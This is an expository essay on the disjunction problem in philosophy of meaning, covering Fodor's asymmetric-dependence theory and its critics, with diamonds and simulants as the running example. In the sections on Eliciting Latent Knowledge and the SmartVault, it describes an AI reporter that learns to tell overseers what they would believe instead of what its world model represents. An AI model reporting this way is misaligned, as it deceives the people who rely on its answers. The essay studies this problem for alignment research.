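# Misidentification and the disjunction problem for human terms in machine ontologies

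## How mistaken uses put fakes into the referent of "diamond"

The disjunction problem, in the philosophy of language and mind, is the problem of explaining what makes a word or thought stand for one kind of thing when several kinds can cause it. People say "diamond" when they see diamonds, but also when they see cubic zirconia, cut glass or moissanite, which can look much the same in a ring. If a word takes its meaning from whatever causes people to use it, then "diamond" seems to mean "diamond or cubic zirconia or glass or moissanite", and nobody who called a glass stone a diamond ever made a mistake. Jerry Fodor (1984) gave the problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Artificial intelligence researchers face it too when an AI system predicts the world using its own categories and someone has to say which of them a human word refers to.

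### The buyer and the causal rule

When a buyer holds up a cubic zirconia and says "this is a diamond", we would ordinarily say that she has misidentified the stone, because she has applied a word to something it is not true of. Her mistake explains why she has a complaint against the seller, and why a laboratory report would correct her as well as add to what she knows about the stone's chemistry. If "diamond" were true of the stone, the report would give her no reason to withdraw her claim.

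Under the naive causal standard, a term *t* refers to every kind *k* whose instances have caused uses of *t*. Cubic zirconias have caused uses of "diamond", including this buyer's, so "diamond" also refers to cubic zirconia, and what she said is true. The problem is general, because any stone that causes someone to use the word adds its kind to the referent. "This is a diamond" could therefore never be false when said because of the stone in view.

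Nobody defends the rule in this bare form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces it only to add that it is too simple. Philosophers start from it anyway because the alternatives look worse. An older idea was that a representation stands for what it resembles. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a photograph of Judy that looks equally like her identical twin, Trudy. It is still a photograph of Judy, and the obvious reason is that she was in front of the camera. Fodor adds that resemblance, unlike representation, runs in both directions. He also wanted to state the conditions under which a symbol represents something without using words such as "refers", "means" or "intends", so that the account would not presuppose the meaning it was supposed to explain. Causation meets that requirement, but he suspected that resemblance might exist only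 in the observer's judgment.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor was writing about mental representations, but his argument applies to spoken words with little change. Suppose that situations of type S generally cause a symbol R, and that this is why R represents S. Sometimes something else, T, causes an R. Fodor calls these occurrences "wild", and a causal theorist will want to count them as errors because they represent S even though T caused them.

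The theorist isn't yet entitled to that description. S and T are each sufficient to cause R, and neither is necessary. If R represents whatever its occurrences causally correlate with, then T is as good a candidate as S for what R represents. The disjunction "S or T" is a better candidate than either, since R correlates with it more closely than with S or T alone. So R represents "S or T", which means that an R caused by T is true and there are no errors.

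A picture can resemble a merely possible unicorn, but only actual things can cause a symbol to occur. If whatever causes a symbol also makes it true, then the symbol is true every time it occurs.

Looking for a community that has never made a mistake does not help. Fodor stresses that the theories he was criticising, chiefly Fred Dretske's, count what *would* cause a symbol as well as what has caused it. Near-colourless moissanite for jewellery was a new product in 1997. A jeweller in 1950 had never seen any, but he would very likely have called it "diamond" if someone had handed him a piece. On a theory that counts hypothetical causes, his word already covered moissanite. The naive causal standard counts only actual causes, but its result is hardly better. Moissanite enters the meaning of "diamond" on the day someone first mistakes it for diamond, so that first use no longer counts as a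 mistake.

Fodor thought that some kind of causal theory was still the best hope for explaining how thoughts can be about things. He did not think any of this refuted causal theories, but he thought their defenders had to explain error.

Ordinary ambiguity is a different matter. "Bank" has two meanings, and a speaker on a given occasion normally has one of them in mind. Someone who says "that's a bank", means the financial kind and is pointing at a mill has said something false, and it stays false if there happens to be a riverbank behind her. A disjunctive meaning is a single meaning with a wide extension. If "diamond" meant "diamond or cubic zirconia", there would be no question of which one the buyer had in mind, and either stone would make her sentence true. (Jade, one name for two minerals, sits awkwardly between these cases.)

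The distality problem is also separate, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it under the same general heading. Light leaves a diamond, an image forms on the retina, a belief forms, and each of these helps cause the word "diamond". The problem is to explain why the word refers to the object at the start of this chain and not to an image of it or a belief about it. The encyclopedia's example is a mental symbol for dogs, which a dog causes by way of a retinal projection of a dog. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, likewise distinguish the points along the causal pathway from the cases of error, and regard the errors as the deeper difficulty.

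Solving either problem leaves the other unsolved. If there were no fakes, the disjunction problem for actual causes would go away, but one could still ask why "diamond" means the stone and not the glitter. Stipulating that words refer to objects at the far end of the causal chain would answer that question, but it would still leave four kinds of object as candidates for the referent.

### Four materials and one instrument

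The example is convenient because the four kinds clearly differ in chemistry. Diamond is typically about 99.95 percent carbon, according to *Diamond Description*, a page by the Gemological Institute of America (GIA). All diamonds share the same chemical composition and crystal structure. Cubic zirconia is crystallised zirconium oxide, which manufacturers grow from a melt. It has been on the market since the late 1970s, according to GIA. Moissanite is silicon carbide. Glass is silicon dioxide with various additives, according to the jeweller Brilliant Earth.

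The trade calls the last three "simulants", meaning stones that look like diamond but are a different material. GIA's *Simulants, Moissanite and Lab-Grown Diamonds* describes them as completely unrelated to diamond at the atomic level. They can still pass for diamond, and GIA concedes in its guide for buyers that cubic zirconia can be convincing in small sizes.

Jewellers therefore use a thermal probe, which tests how readily a stone conducts heat away from a warm tip. Diamond's thermal conductivity is about 2,000 watts per metre-kelvin. The gem dealer Skyjems puts cubic zirconia at about 2 and glass at about 1, so the probe easily rejects both. But in *Synthetic Moissanite*, Nassau, McClure and colleagues (1997) found that moissanite, then a new material, had thermal properties so close to diamond's that the probes then on sale reacted to it as if it were diamond. They could still tell the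 two apart by eye, because moissanite splits light into two rays, which makes the edges of its facets look double.

People have continued to mistake moissanite for diamond since then. Gems & Gemology's *Synthetic Moissanite with Fraudulent GIA Inscription* (2020) describes a 1.02-carat stone that a client sent to GIA's Johannesburg laboratory for grading as a diamond. It carried a forged inscription with the report number of a real diamond of the same weight. Because moissanite is less dense than diamond, the stone's measurements did not match those in the report, and spectroscopy confirmed that it was synthetic moissanite.

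### The stone record

Much of what follows uses the invented numbers in the table below. The table covers 4,220 imagined encounters between people and stones, and shows how often people used the word "diamond", once after only a glance and once after a test with a thermal probe.

| Kind of stone | Encounters | Called "diamond" at a glance | Called "diamond" after a thermal probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
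| Diamond | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Cubic zirconia | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Glass | 3,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Moissanite | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 4,220 | 700 | 220 |

If "diamond" means diamond, then 510 of the 700 uses at a glance are misidentifications. Under the naive causal standard none of them is, because each of the four kinds has caused some uses and so belongs to the referent. Proportions don't matter under this standard, so 90 glances at glass out of 3,000 are enough to put glass into the referent, and even one would have been enough.

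Fodor's version of the argument uses correlation, which gives a slightly different answer on this record. The fit between a category and the word can be measured with the correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no quantities, which is 1 when the two always match. When stones are judged at a glance, being a diamond correlates with the word "diamond" at 0.47. Being a diamond, a cubic zirconia or a moissanite correlates with it at 0.57, the highest score for any combination of the four kinds. Glass is excluded because people seldom mistake it for diamond. Under a rule of best correlation, the buyer would therefore be right to call her cubic zirconia a diamond, while a man who made the same error about a piece of glass would be wrong. The rule makes some error possible, but it has little else to recommend it.

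The probe excludes cubic zirconia and glass, and it recovers the ten diamonds that people missed at a glance. But the word then has a correlation of 1 with "diamond or moissanite" and only 0.95 with diamond alone. The disjunction fits the careful uses better than diamond alone does, so careful testing may not be enough by itself to make "diamond" mean diamond. A further test for double refraction would exclude moissanite, but the same problem would return with any simulant that passed both tests. On a theory that counts what would cause the word, the problem arises even if nobody has made such a simulant.

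### A vault, a camera and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI version of the diamond example. In an imaginary building called the SmartVault, an AI system operates many sensors and locks to protect a diamond. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it needs a world model, an internal structure that tracks what is going on in the room. The system then searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people.

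Some actions will produce good-looking images for bad reasons, such as a fake on the pedestal or a tampered camera. The predictor's world model may well represent what happened, since it could hardly have predicted the images otherwise, but the images do not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses the world model to answer questions in human language. People train it on the question "Is the diamond there?", using scenes simple enough for them to be confident of the answer.

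Two different reporters could do well in that training. A direct translator answers according to what the world model represents as true. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a human observer would believe on seeing the images. The two give identical answers when the observers are right, so there is no evident reason for training to favour the translator. When the observers are wrong, training favours the simulator, because the labels come from people and the simulator copies their mistakes.

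Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have turned that remark into a theorem. They consider an agent that performs optimally, by the standard of its training objective, under any change in its environment. If the evaluator who grades its answers makes mistakes with a learnable pattern, then every such agent simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. A labeller who cannot tell cubic zirconia from diamond in a photograph makes mistakes of this kind. The same outcome remains a risk if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them under other conditions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under several grades of oversight, still describes its problem in terms of the same two reporters.

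Getting the direct translator would not remove the whole difficulty. The translator has to map some category in the world model onto the word "diamond", and reporting honestly what the model represents does not determine which category that is. Suppose the model distinguishes all four materials. Compare a translator that maps "diamond" onto diamond alone with one that maps it onto all four. The table gives their answers to "is the diamond there?", and those of a human simulator, assuming the human observer cannot see anything wrong.

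| On the pedestal | Camera | Translator, diamond only | Translator, all four kinds | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cubic zirconia, after a swap | Working | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Playing an old recording | No | No | Yes |

The translator with the wide category differs from a human simulator because it reports the empty pedestal, which the simulator misses. Its answer about the swap is true under its own translation, and that translation is correct by the naive causal standard, but the owner of the vault has still lost her diamond. The simulator's failure in the last row resembles the distality problem, since its answer depends on the image rather than the object. The wide translator's failure is the disjunction problem, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

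Friedl and colleagues explicitly leave this part aside. They assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. So their theorems apply once somebody has settled what "diamond" refers to.

### Locating a definition inside a model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a site about AI alignment, starts from a precise chemical definition: the amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. This excludes every simulant in the record. Cubic zirconia and ordinary glass contain almost no carbon, and each carbon atom in moissanite is bonded to four silicon atoms.

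Arbital chose the diamond example to show how much remains to be done. Suppose a world model stores each atom as a token with a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. A programmer who knows this format can measure the amount of diamond by counting the tokens numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. A programmer who doesn't know the format can't do this. A program that predicts a camera's output well may contain an atomically detailed picture of the room, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in it. Arbital calls this the problem of unknown representation. A related problem, unknown substrate, is that our own account of what diamond consists of may not be final. In Arbital's example, programmers who know of atoms but not of nuclei write their count for a model made of atoms, and there is nothing for it to apply to in a world of protons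 and quantum fields.

An ontology is the set of categories a person or model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues expect mismatches between our ontology and a machine's to be messier than a change from atoms to nuclei. In their simple case, a predictor stores what is at every point in space, and a reporter can compute where the diamond is by going through the points. They worry most about models whose internal structure a person would not recognise as categories at all.

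Comparing models with one another will not supply what is missing either. Several researchers have observed that large models trained on different data organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, and some conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that such comparisons measure only whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as alike, and so cannot show why an internal state has one content rather than another. For example, two models that both group moissanite with diamond would agree perfectly.

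The chemical definition has a different kind of limit. It specifies which kind diamond is, but doesn't explain why people who had never heard of carbon were referring to that kind when they said "diamond". Anyone who supplies the definition has already chosen among the four disjuncts. That choice is easy for "diamond", but most of the words that people would want to use in questioning an AI system can't be defined by a formula.

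### What a repair has to do

A repair of the causal rule must leave room for error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the conditions for saying that part of a computing system represents anything. On the stone record, some of the 700 uses at a glance must therefore be false. That requirement is easy to meet, since even a rule on which "diamond" means glass would make 610 of them false. The repair must also select the right disjunct, for a reason that does not assume the answer. Philosophers have looked for that reason in the way some causes depend on others, in normal conditions and biological functions, and in the numbers of uses themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution and a recurring suspicion that the proposals tacitly assume facts about meaning.

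An engineer may be more willing than Fodor was to presuppose intentions when explaining reference, but saying that "diamond" refers to whatever the labellers intended doesn't solve the problem. Their intentions are thoughts about diamonds, and the same four stones have been causing those thoughts.

Finally, the repair has to work for new cases. A list of 4,220 correct verdicts would allow for mistaken uses and pick out the diamonds, but it couldn't classify a stone that isn't on it, which might be a laboratory-grown diamond or a simulant that nobody has made yet. Arbital's example is a crystal of carbon-14, which bonds exactly as ordinary carbon does but has two more neutrons per atom.

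## The asymmetric-dependence repair

Fodor's own repair, presented in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined in *A Theory of Content* (1990), identifies the right disjunct by how some causes of a word depend on others. In his account, mistakes depend on correct use. People call cubic zirconia "diamond" because they call diamonds "diamond" and cubic zirconia looks like diamond. If they stopped calling cubic zirconia "diamond", they would still call diamonds "diamond". When B causes a word only because A does, and not the other way round, B's link to the word depends asymmetrically on A's. Fodor proposed that a word refers to the kind whose link to it all the other links depend on in this way.

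The repair has the advantage of covering more than misidentification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of asking someone what kind of animal is named "Fido". The question makes her think of dogs, but she hasn't mistaken the question for a dog. Similarly, the question "What do people put in engagement rings?" may cause someone to say "diamond" when there is no stone in the room. Under the naive causal standard, the referent of "diamond" would then include the question as well as glass. Fodor can answer that the question causes the word only because diamonds do.

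Other causal theorists had tried to describe circumstances in which only diamonds would cause "diamond". Fodor thought this approach was mistaken. In *Naturalizing Content*, Paul Boghossian quotes Fodor's objection that thoughts of cows have all sorts of causes and are still thoughts of cows. For example, thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows without any error.

### Three conditions

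The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the core of the theory as three conditions, which together are sufficient for a symbol "X" to mean X:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything other than an X actually causes "X"s, its doing so depends asymmetrically on the law that Xs do.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and does not concern how the links arose.

The "law" in question can have exceptions, unlike a law of physics. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, a lecture on Fodor's theory, compares it to a geologist's claim that one stratum lies below another, other things being equal. So it doesn't matter that people in the stone record missed ten of the 200 diamonds at a glance. The requirement still excludes flukes. An apple might once have led somebody to say "diamond", but there is no law that apples lead people to say it.

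It does not exclude the fakes, because people regularly call cubic zirconia "diamond". Putnam suggests that the law might mean only that Xs frequently cause the word, or perhaps that they cause it more often than any other single kind does. The second reading gives the wrong answer on the stone record, where cubic zirconia causes 400 of the uses at a glance and diamond causes only 190.

The dependence condition therefore has to exclude the fakes, and it also has to exclude the disjunction. Suppose it is a law that things which are either diamonds or cubic zirconias cause "diamond". By the encyclopedia's argument, breaking the diamond law would break this one too, since diamonds are the only reason why either stone causes the word. Breaking the disjunctive law need not break the diamond law, because diamonds might be enough by themselves. (Fodor explained this step in one way in 1987 and in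 another in 1990, and according to the encyclopedia's notes neither explanation matches this one.)

The theory still allows words to have a disjunctive meaning. "Simulant" is true of cubic zirconia, glass and moissanite. People could stop applying it to any one of them and go on applying it to the others. None of the links therefore depends on another, so the word covers all three.

Fodor requires the dependence to hold at one time, which lets him handle a case from Pavlov. A dog salivates when it gets food, and after a bell has accompanied the food often enough, the dog salivates at the bell too. The bell has this effect only because food had it, yet nobody would say that salivation means food. Fodor can explain why not, because the bell's effect depends on food in the dog's past. If food stopped making the dog salivate today, the bell could still do so.

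### Two ways to break the diamond link

The stone record contains half of what the theory requires, because the thermal probe breaks the link from cubic zirconia to the word but leaves the link from diamond intact.

The record has no column for people who don't call diamonds "diamond", so we have to imagine the other half. The most natural way is to suppose that English speakers had used a different word for the stone, perhaps "adamant". A buyer looking at a cubic zirconia would then have said "this is an adamant". Fodor's theory is most persuasive in this case, where diamonds lose their link to the word "diamond" and cubic zirconia loses its link too.

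But the diamond link can break in more than one way. Robert Cummins makes this point with mice and shrews in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor. Mice cause a person to think "mouse" because they have a certain look, and shrews cause the same thought because they share that look. The chain has two parts, from animal to look and from look to thought, and either can fail. The table applies this to the stones.

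| What changes | Diamonds still cause "diamond"? | Cubic zirconias still cause "diamond"? |
|---|---|---|
| People stop responding to the look with "diamond" | No | No |
| Diamonds lose the look | No | Yes |
| People learn to see a difference in cubic zirconias | Yes | No |

If people stop calling things that look like diamonds "diamonds", both diamonds and cubic zirconia lose the name. If diamonds change their look instead, cubic zirconia keeps the name. To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to break the link between look and word for diamonds, but the link between stone and look for cubic zirconia. If he breaks the link between look and word for both, each stone's connection to the word depends on the other's, and if he breaks the link between stone and look for both, neither does. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against a defender who simply accepts this difference in treatment,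 but he doubts that such contrived conditions could be why a thought is about mice and not mice or shrews.

The treatment may be less contrived than he suggests, since the single rule of changing as little as possible could justify it. Teaching people to tell cubic zirconia from diamond is a smaller change than abolishing the practice of judging by looks. And it would take a smaller change for English to have a different word for diamond than for diamonds to look different. Suppose cutters stopped polishing diamonds but kept polishing cubic zirconia. Most buyers would then see the familiar glitter only in fakes, and would call the fakes "diamond". But miners and gemmologists would still recognise a rough diamond, so diamonds would still sometimes cause the word. To break the link completely by changing how diamonds look, someone would have to disguise them from the experts too.

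Putnam questions the seemingly safe half of the asymmetry, the claim that cats would still cause people to say "cat" if pictures of cats didn't. If pictures didn't, he suggests, the most likely reason would be that most people had no idea what cats look like, and then cats would seldom cause the word either. He allows that Fodor could appeal to biologists, who would still recognize cats. People who pretend to be soldiers are his harder example. As long as "soldier" means soldier, some people will falsely claim to be soldiers, and others will believe them. If impostors never caused people to say "soldier", that would almost certainly be because the word meant something else, and then soldiers wouldn't cause it either.

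The thermal probe answers this for cubic zirconia, a known simulant with a known test, but not for fakes in general. The moissanite with a forged GIA inscription was an impostor in much the same sense as Putnam's soldiers. As long as "diamond" means diamond, swindlers have a reason to get people to apply the word to other stones, and some will succeed. Fodor could imagine people who detect every impostor, but Putnam thinks such people are extremely remote from us.

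### Which altered world is nearest

These disputes are all about which imaginary change is the smallest. Fodor disliked explaining laws in terms of possible worlds, but did so for want of anything better. Boghossian quotes the resulting formula. Applied to diamonds, it means that some possible world in which only diamonds cause "diamond" is nearer to our own than any world in which some other things cause "diamond" and diamonds don't. Fodor needs the word "nearer" because there are also worlds in which "diamond" is the ordinary name for glass. In those worlds glass causes the word and diamonds don't, so he can't call them impossible, only further away.

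Fodor defended his measure of distance with the standard example of XYZ, an imaginary liquid that people cannot tell from water, although its chemistry is different. Before people could apply "water" to only one of the two liquids, something would have to change so that they could tell them apart, such as the arrival of new instruments. Applying the word only to XYZ would require a further change, because at present people are disposed to apply "water" only to what is the same kind of stuff as their local samples, which are H₂O. That extra change makes the world where "water" applies only to XYZ more distant than the world where it applies only to H₂O.

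The argument works well for diamond and cubic zirconia. A thermal probe separates them, and people could use the same probe whether they meant to keep "diamond" for the stones that pass or for the stones that fail. The world where they keep it for cubic zirconia is therefore further away only because people there mean to do something different with the word.

Boghossian objects that the physical changes need not be equal. Perhaps a slight change to the tissue in our noses would let us smell XYZ wherever it was, but no change that simple would let us detect H₂O. Then a small physical change and a small change of intention would lead to the XYZ world, but only a large physical change would lead to the H₂O world.

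Moissanite shows how this could happen with real stones. A magnifier is enough to identify moissanite by its doubled facet edges, but identifying diamond takes a magnifier to exclude moissanite and a thermal probe to exclude the other two. For people to say "diamond" only of diamonds, everyone would therefore need both instruments. They could say it only of moissanite with just the magnifier, but their intentions would have to change. Whether the diamond world is nearer depends on whether giving everyone a thermal probe is a smaller change than altering their intentions.

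Fodor replied to the charge of circularity that the change in disposition counts as a change however one describes it, so he need not mention that it is an intention. That is fair when everything else is equal, but otherwise he has to say how much the change counts in measuring how near a world is. Giving it extra weight because it is an intention would bring meaning back into the account, and Boghossian argues that on a purely physical measure the wrong world may be the nearer one.

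### Images, electrodes and an apprentice

A diamond causes the word by way of an image in somebody's eye, so the distality problem comes up again. Suppose for simplicity that only one pattern of glitter ever leads people to say "diamond". If the glitter stopped causing the word, diamonds would stop causing it too. But if diamonds lost their glitter, they would stop causing the word, while the glitter would still cause it. The link from diamonds therefore depends asymmetrically on the link from the glitter, and by Fodor's conditions "diamond" means the glitter.

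Fodor replied that no single pattern plays this part. Given suitable background beliefs, almost any sensory evidence, even a whiff, can make a person think of a cow. Likewise, a jeweller may recognise a diamond by its sparkle, the reading on a probe, or remembering whose ring it was. The list of possible intermediaries is endless, and Fodor denied that an open-ended disjunction could be the meaning of a simple term.

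According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this changes the problem without solving it. If diamonds cause the word by many routes, they can still cause it after any one route has closed. Each sensory pattern can also still cause the word after diamonds have stopped producing that pattern. There may then be no link on which all the others depend, and the conditions would assign the word no meaning.

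Boghossian provisionally accepts Fodor's reply and uses it against him. If background beliefs can lead a person from almost any evidence to the thought of a diamond, they can also lead her to that thought from almost any other object. In his example, someone sees a currawong, believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, and concludes that it is a magpie. He also argues that Fodor's formula, like the theories Fodor rejected, needs a situation in which only the right kind causes the word. Describing one would require excluding every belief that could mislead the speaker, and there is no end to those either. Fodor granted that his theory refers to such situations, but said that they would break the psychological laws of our world and that he had never claimed they could occur in it. Boghossian thinks they are equally hard to describe whether or not they could occur.

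Some causes of a thought bypass the senses. A surgeon might use an electrode to trigger the brain event that normally occurs when someone thinks of diamonds. The electrode would work even if diamonds did not cause that event, so the electrode's link to the event does not depend on the diamonds' link, and the dependence condition fails. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised this objection in 1994. In their encyclopedia entry, they add that if almost any brain event can be produced artificially, few mental symbols will satisfy the conditions. The entry gives no reply from Fodor. Because the dependence condition includes the word "actually", it may still hold for a speaker who has never had an electrode in her head. The word helps less with an artificial neural network, since engineers often set a network's internal states by hand to see what happens.

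A different objection concerns a speaker who learned the word from fakes alone. Cummins imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews instead. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not. Nobody would have trained her if the tribe had not needed mice, and without the shrews she would not have the thought that a mouse could cause. The thought's link to mice and its link to shrews therefore depend on each other, so Cummins concludes that on Fodor's theory it is about mice or shrews, when in fact it is about mice. An apprentice jeweller who had handled only cubic zirconia, because her employer would not trust her with diamonds, would be in a similar position.

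Fodor replied that only present dispositions count, however the speaker acquired them. Cummins calls this rather ad hoc, which seems harsh, since the example of the salivating dog already gave Fodor a reason to ignore history. But the reply doesn't settle what the apprentice means. At present she responds to a look that both stones share, and where the chain breaks again determines whether her use of the word for one stone depends on her use of it for the other.

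### Kinds that nobody can tell apart

A jeweller in 1997 who relied entirely on a thermal probe could not tell moissanite from diamond, so anything that stopped one stone from causing the word "diamond" would also have stopped the other. This makes the dependence symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the two minerals called jade, at a time when nobody could distinguish them chemically. It concludes that, by Fodor's conditions, "jade" could mean neither mineral. The word could not mean jade in general either, because the link from jade and the links from the two minerals would also depend on each other. Cummins assumes that symmetric dependence produces a disjunctive meaning, but on the encyclopedia's reading it produces no meaning at all.

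The 1997 jeweller could have told moissanite from diamond, because a magnifier would have shown the doubled edges. Fodor can therefore say that in the nearest world where moissanite isn't called "diamond", jewellers look more closely and still call diamonds "diamond". The objection is stronger when no instrument could help. Boghossian imagines a substance on Pluto, ABC, that differs from water only in gravitational fields so strong that no human could survive long enough to take a measurement. Since nobody could ever tell ABC from water, we could never be in a situation where one caused us to use "water" and the other didn't. Yet Boghossian says that "water" is not true of ABC.

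Fodor accepted that this was a problem and added the requirement that some uses of the word must actually have been caused by the kind it refers to. ABC on Pluto has never caused anyone to say "water", so the word does not refer to it. The same requirement would keep "diamond" from covering a perfect simulant that nobody has yet made.

Boghossian thinks this requirement rules out too much and achieves too little. It prevents any simple term from referring to a kind that has no instances, whereas "unicorn" could otherwise get its meaning from a law about what unicorns would cause if there were any. The requirement also helps only while ABC stays on Pluto. If there were traces of ABC in our lakes, it would occasionally cause someone to say "water" and so satisfy the requirement, but Boghossian thinks it would still be an impurity, as iron pyrites is in a sample of gold. Fodor conceded that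 his theory was still slightly verificationist, meaning that it makes what a speaker can think about depend on what she could check, but he considered this harmless. Boghossian sees no reason why having a word for one kind should depend on being able to tell it from another.

### Whether meaning explains the dependence

Fodor needs to explain why cubic zirconia's link to "diamond" depends on diamond's without appealing to what "diamond" means, because he wanted the dependence to explain the meaning. He therefore can't say that the buyer knows what "diamond" means and takes the stone for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this objection by considering the brain. A thought is presumably some set of chemical events, and many things should be able to produce those events independently of one another. It is hard to see why foxes could produce them only because dogs can, unless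 the thought already means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs.

The "adamant" example is weak because it relies on our imagining that English speakers meant something different by the word. That was the only reason it seemed obvious that cubic zirconia would stop causing people to say "adamant" if diamonds did. Putnam says that if someone asked him what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", he would ask what situation the person had in mind. If the answer was that "cat" referred to something else, he could say what would follow, but the example would then presuppose reference, which it was meant to help define.

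Fodor thought it enough that his conditions contained no words like "means" or "refers". Protons cause people to think of protons by way of instruments, theories and inferences, all of which involve meaning. In a passage Cummins quotes, Fodor says this does not matter, because only the existence of a reliable link counts, not the mechanism that produces it. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the substance people once identified with heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition avoids circular language, but nobody would learn from it what caloric was.

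Putnam doubts that Fodor has even avoided intentional language. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, we call the stuck valve the cause, and not the absence of a hole elsewhere in the vessel, although the explosion depended on both. Which factor we call "the cause" depends on our interests, and we can't have an interest in something unless we can already think about it. If Fodor instead counted every contributing factor as a cause, his theory would imply that "cat" refers to the past behaviour of English speakers. That behaviour contributes to every use of the word, and cats could not cause anyone to say "cat" if past speakers had not established it. But if cats did not cause uses of the word, past speakers would still have contributed to its use for something else. The link from cats would therefore depend on the link from past behaviour, and not the reverse. Fodor defends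 his use of the ordinary notion of cause by pointing out that geologists use it without anyone objecting. Putnam replies that the geologists' notion also reflects human interests.

Fodor could also reply that his conditions are only sufficient ones, so his critics must find a case where they hold and the meaning comes out wrong. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this defence, arguing that one must also ask whether the laws governing an actual thinker's symbols show the required dependence. That seems right for anyone who wants to use the theory, because conditions that nothing satisfies would not tell us what any word refers to. Adams and Aizawa (1992), in *“X” means X*, had already attacked Fodor's revised conditions as both too strong and too weak.

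### Running the test on a world model

To use the repair on the SmartVault, its developers would have to find the category in the world model whose link to "diamond" all the other links depend on. They could break each category's link to what the labellers say, one at a time, and see which other links broke with it. They would not need names for the categories in advance, but they would need to have located them. They would also need either real experiments on the labellers or a world model detailed enough to predict what the labellers would say in situations that had never arisen.

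Some of these interventions are easy. Giving the labellers a thermal probe breaks the link from cubic zirconia. Breaking the link from diamond is harder to specify, for the reason Cummins gave. If the developers tell the labellers to stop using the word, every link breaks at once and the experiment does not favour any category. If they alter how diamonds look on camera, the other stones keep the name. The developers need a rule for choosing between such interventions that doesn't require them to know already which category the word refers to.

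The rule would have to include a measure of which altered world is nearest. The measure might count how many variables in the model have to change, or use the probability the model assigns to the change. Either measure would depend on how the model stores information. One model might have a single variable for how well a stone conducts heat, while another spreads the same information over thousands. The two models could make identical predictions, yet the smallest change could be different in each, and so could the referent of "diamond".

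The vault also weakens Fodor's reply about intermediaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unrealistic to suppose that a single sensory pattern lies between dogs and thoughts of dogs. For people who label scenes from one camera, that supposition is close to true. They never touch the stone or ask who owned it, so everything that leads them to say "diamond" comes from the image. The link from diamonds to their labels then depends asymmetrically on the link from a certain kind of image, so the test would select the category "looks like a diamond on camera". A reporter that used this category would behave like a human simulator. Developers could make this less likely by collecting labels from people who also weigh the stones, probe them and examine them under magnification, so that no short list of images accounts for the labels.

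Even then the test would miss some words that people might want a reporter to use. Putnam defines a "superbillionaire" as someone with at least a hundred billion dollars, and supposes that the few who exist have kept their wealth secret. Superbillionaires may never have caused anyone to use the word, but it still refers to them. Fodor could limit his theory to words that lack definitions. Putnam answers that someone would first have to interpret the language to know which words those are.

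## The normal-conditions and function repairs

Fodor offered asymmetric dependence as an alternative to theories that explain a word's meaning by the circumstances in which people use it, or by the job it does. These theories start from the fact that people are sometimes badly placed to judge. Suppose a buyer looks through a shop window at a cubic zirconia ring a metre away, under spotlights that would make almost anything glitter, and says "that's a diamond". It seems reasonable that this encounter should not affect what "diamond" means, but the theories differ about which encounters should.

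### Which causes fix the meaning

Dennis Stampe gave an early version in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with trees. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. In a year of very bad weather it may not add a ring, and the stump will make the tree look younger than it was. The rings still represent years, because that is what they match when the weather is normal. Stampe wrote of "fidelity conditions". On this approach, "diamond" means whatever kind of stone causes people to say it when they see the stone close up, in good light and with nothing in the way. The cubic zirconia in the window causes the word under worse conditions, so it doesn't affect the meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that Stampe explained good conditions biologically, as those that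 guarantee that the mechanisms producing a thought work well. (They are circumstances, whereas the "normal reason" that the Alignment Research Center looks for behind an observation is a mechanism.)

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines information strictly. A state carries the information that a stone is a diamond only if, given that state and certain background conditions, the probability that the stone is a diamond is 1. Information in this sense is never false, so Dretske needed something else to explain mistakes. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise his answer, a mental state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period. For example, a teacher might have an apprentice jeweller sort stones in good light until she says "diamond" to diamonds and nothing else. If the cubic zirconia in the window later prompts her to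 say the word, she has made a mistake, because her training had already fixed its meaning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske developed the idea in terms of function: learning gives an internal state the function of indicating diamonds, which it may later perform badly.

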